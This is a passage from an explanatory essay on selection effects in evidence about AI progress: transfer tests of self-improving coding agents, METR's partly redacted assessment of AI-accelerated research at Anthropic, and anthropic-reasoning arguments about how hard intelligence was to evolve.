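The top result in the table is the strongest evidence that the gain was real. Polyglot scores played no part in selecting the SWE-bench agent, yet it doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot. It also came within two points of the 30.7% that the best agent from the Polyglot run scored on the full benchmark.

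The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the SWE-bench agent ran on the same 200 tasks as before and its code might suit those tasks better than others. Lucky attempts from the original run don't count again, though, since a new model makes new attempts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Polyglot agent's improvements also generalize across models, but its gains of little more than one point could easily be chance. The starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini. The edits may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

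In another test, the search used only Python tasks from Polyglot. Its best agent did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a search that had used all of them. Together, the transfer tests make it very unlikely that luck produced the whole improvement, although the same team ran them and they cover only programming.

### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

Sometimes an outsider has seen the evidence but can't publish it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff assessed AI research at Anthropic by working there for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR, the redactions removed most of the key evidence, and Anthropic described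 them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they usually don't when a team abandons a run. But they can't check how METR weighed the missing evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

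The results METR did publish leave a wide range of possible speedups. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless writes, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

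Picking the best of many scores makes a result look better, but withholding evidence can make progress look slower. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

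### Why evolved observers always find a success

We could not have observed evolution failing to produce human intelligence, because we would not have existed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this affects a strong version of the possibility inference, in which David Chalmers and others have argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers probably can too, and before long.

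The argument assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces intelligence. In both worlds, everyone who investigates finds that evolution produced their ancestors.

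One of Lenski's twelve populations evolved to use citrate. If we could see only that one, we would have a similar problem, because we couldn't tell whether every population does this or one in a million.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence for the easier world. The two main positions lead to different answers to the following puzzle. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

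According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.01}=\frac{100}{101}$$

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

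If we apply self-sampling to the group of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved doesn't help us decide between the two worlds, because all such beings observe that they evolved in either world. Self-indication multiplies the odds of the easy world relative to the hard one by $10^{1000}$, because the easy world contains that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. People who already find self-indication convincing can accept that, but it has other strange consequences. For example, if we start out thinking it even slightly possible that there are infinitely many observers like us, we should become certain of it. Anyone who rejects self-indication has to look for evidence in the details of evolution's history.

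### How many lucky steps?

One such detail is how long humans took to appear. The physicist Brandon Carter observed in 1983 that it was about 4.5 billion years, roughly as long as Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about that long, the match would be a coincidence in Carter's view, since he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the sun. He concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet can support life, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

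On this view, our ancestors passed through one or more hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) updates the estimate of how many there were and defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time."

If we see only successes, we can't infer from their timing how hard the hard steps were. Robin Hanson explained this with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about people who open all five in time. For them, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but each of the others takes about 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take them about as long as the other hard ones.

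It does give some information about how many there were. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that complete them all within the habitable period $t_h$, the share that have finished by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{t_h}\right)^n$$

Suppose Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left after the 4.5 billion that have passed. If intelligence required one hard step, 80% of the planets that produced it would have done so as early as Earth did. With seven hard steps, the share would be about a fifth, and with twenty, about 1%. Our history could therefore include a few extremely lucky events, but hardly hundreds. Hard steps also tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

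*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. Life and Earth's surface changed together, and early Earth was unsuitable for humans and perhaps also for complex cells and animals. We may have arrived late because the right conditions took billions of years to develop. If so, Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have delayed us, and our late arrival no longer shows that intelligence is improbable.

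Supporters of hard steps usually look for events that happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. But a trait can seem unique because every other lineage that had it died out. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have disproved his.

Andrew Watson defends a revised version of the hard steps model in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025). Watson accepts that the environment took a long time to change, but argues that unlikely biological events started the changes. For example, photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved only once, and hundreds of millions of years passed before oxygen built up in the air. Allowing for such delays, the likely number of hard steps is two or three, rather than three to six.

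For AI, which steps were hard matters more than how many there were. Engineers don't need to reinvent photosynthesis, because computers run on electricity. It would be more worrying if the evolution of brains had depended on luck. All eight lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compiled include the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, although they think there are grounds to question this.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

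Convergent evolution, in which lineages develop the same ability independently, gives better evidence about brains. Observers must find that every step needed to produce them happened at least once, but they need not find that any step happened twice. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, so they can't be very improbable on a planet like ours.

Several kinds of animal also evolved intelligence separately from humans. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, on a third branch, may be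 comparable to great apes in intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that going from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is probably not extremely hard. They are less confident about the steps before and after. Nervous systems evolved only once, and all the clever animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that was improbable and essential. Eyes show how this could happen, since they all use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had.

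No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergence can't show how hard the last steps to it were. The brains of octopuses and crows might work in ways that don't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other problems. But the absence of a second species like us is weak evidence that those steps were hard, because humans wiped out many of their competitors and took over the niche another such species would have needed.

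### Which filter can people remove?

A team willing to spend the resources can remove most selective reporting by announcing its runs before starting, publishing the failures, and testing the chosen agent once on tasks that had no role in the search. That test takes little compute compared with the search. Evidence like Anthropic's is harder to disclose, because publishing it could speed up the company's competitors, which would be harmful if AI is already advancing too fast to be safe. Letting an outside evaluator see everything and say what it had to leave out of its report is a reasonable compromise, though readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

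Better reporting can't remove observer selection, because every fossil on Earth comes from the one history that led to us. Convergent evolution reduces the problem but leaves the origin of nervous systems and the last steps to human intelligence uncertain. Other planets would help more, since we can observe them whether or not anyone evolved there. Watson predicts that astronomers may find atmospheres like early Earth's but probably none like Earth's after oxygen built up. If oxygen-rich living planets were common, the steps Watson considers hard would look much easier. But telescopes probably won't show how often such planets produce brains.

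### What remains of the possibility inference

The possibility inference starts from the fact that unguided natural selection produced human intelligence. Observer selection doesn't cast doubt on that fact, and one success is enough to show that intelligence can arise without a designer. But the inference also assumes that engineers can run a search with whatever resources natural selection needed. If natural selection needed a vast number of planets and happened to succeed on ours, engineers can't run a search on that scale.

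Shulman and Bostrom judge that observer selection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. The argument has strong support under the self-indication assumption, and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption when combined with evidence from convergence and timing. They are more doubtful about literally repeating evolution on a computer. They estimate that doing this in a year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, while the fastest computer at the time managed $10^{16}$. A more efficient search would need far less computing power, but they couldn't say how much less.

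The record of AI research is now better evidence than evolution that engineers can build intelligent systems. Selective reporting biases this record, but observer selection doesn't, because we would still be here if every attempt at AI had failed. The record doesn't show, however, that a search could succeed without human writing to learn from.
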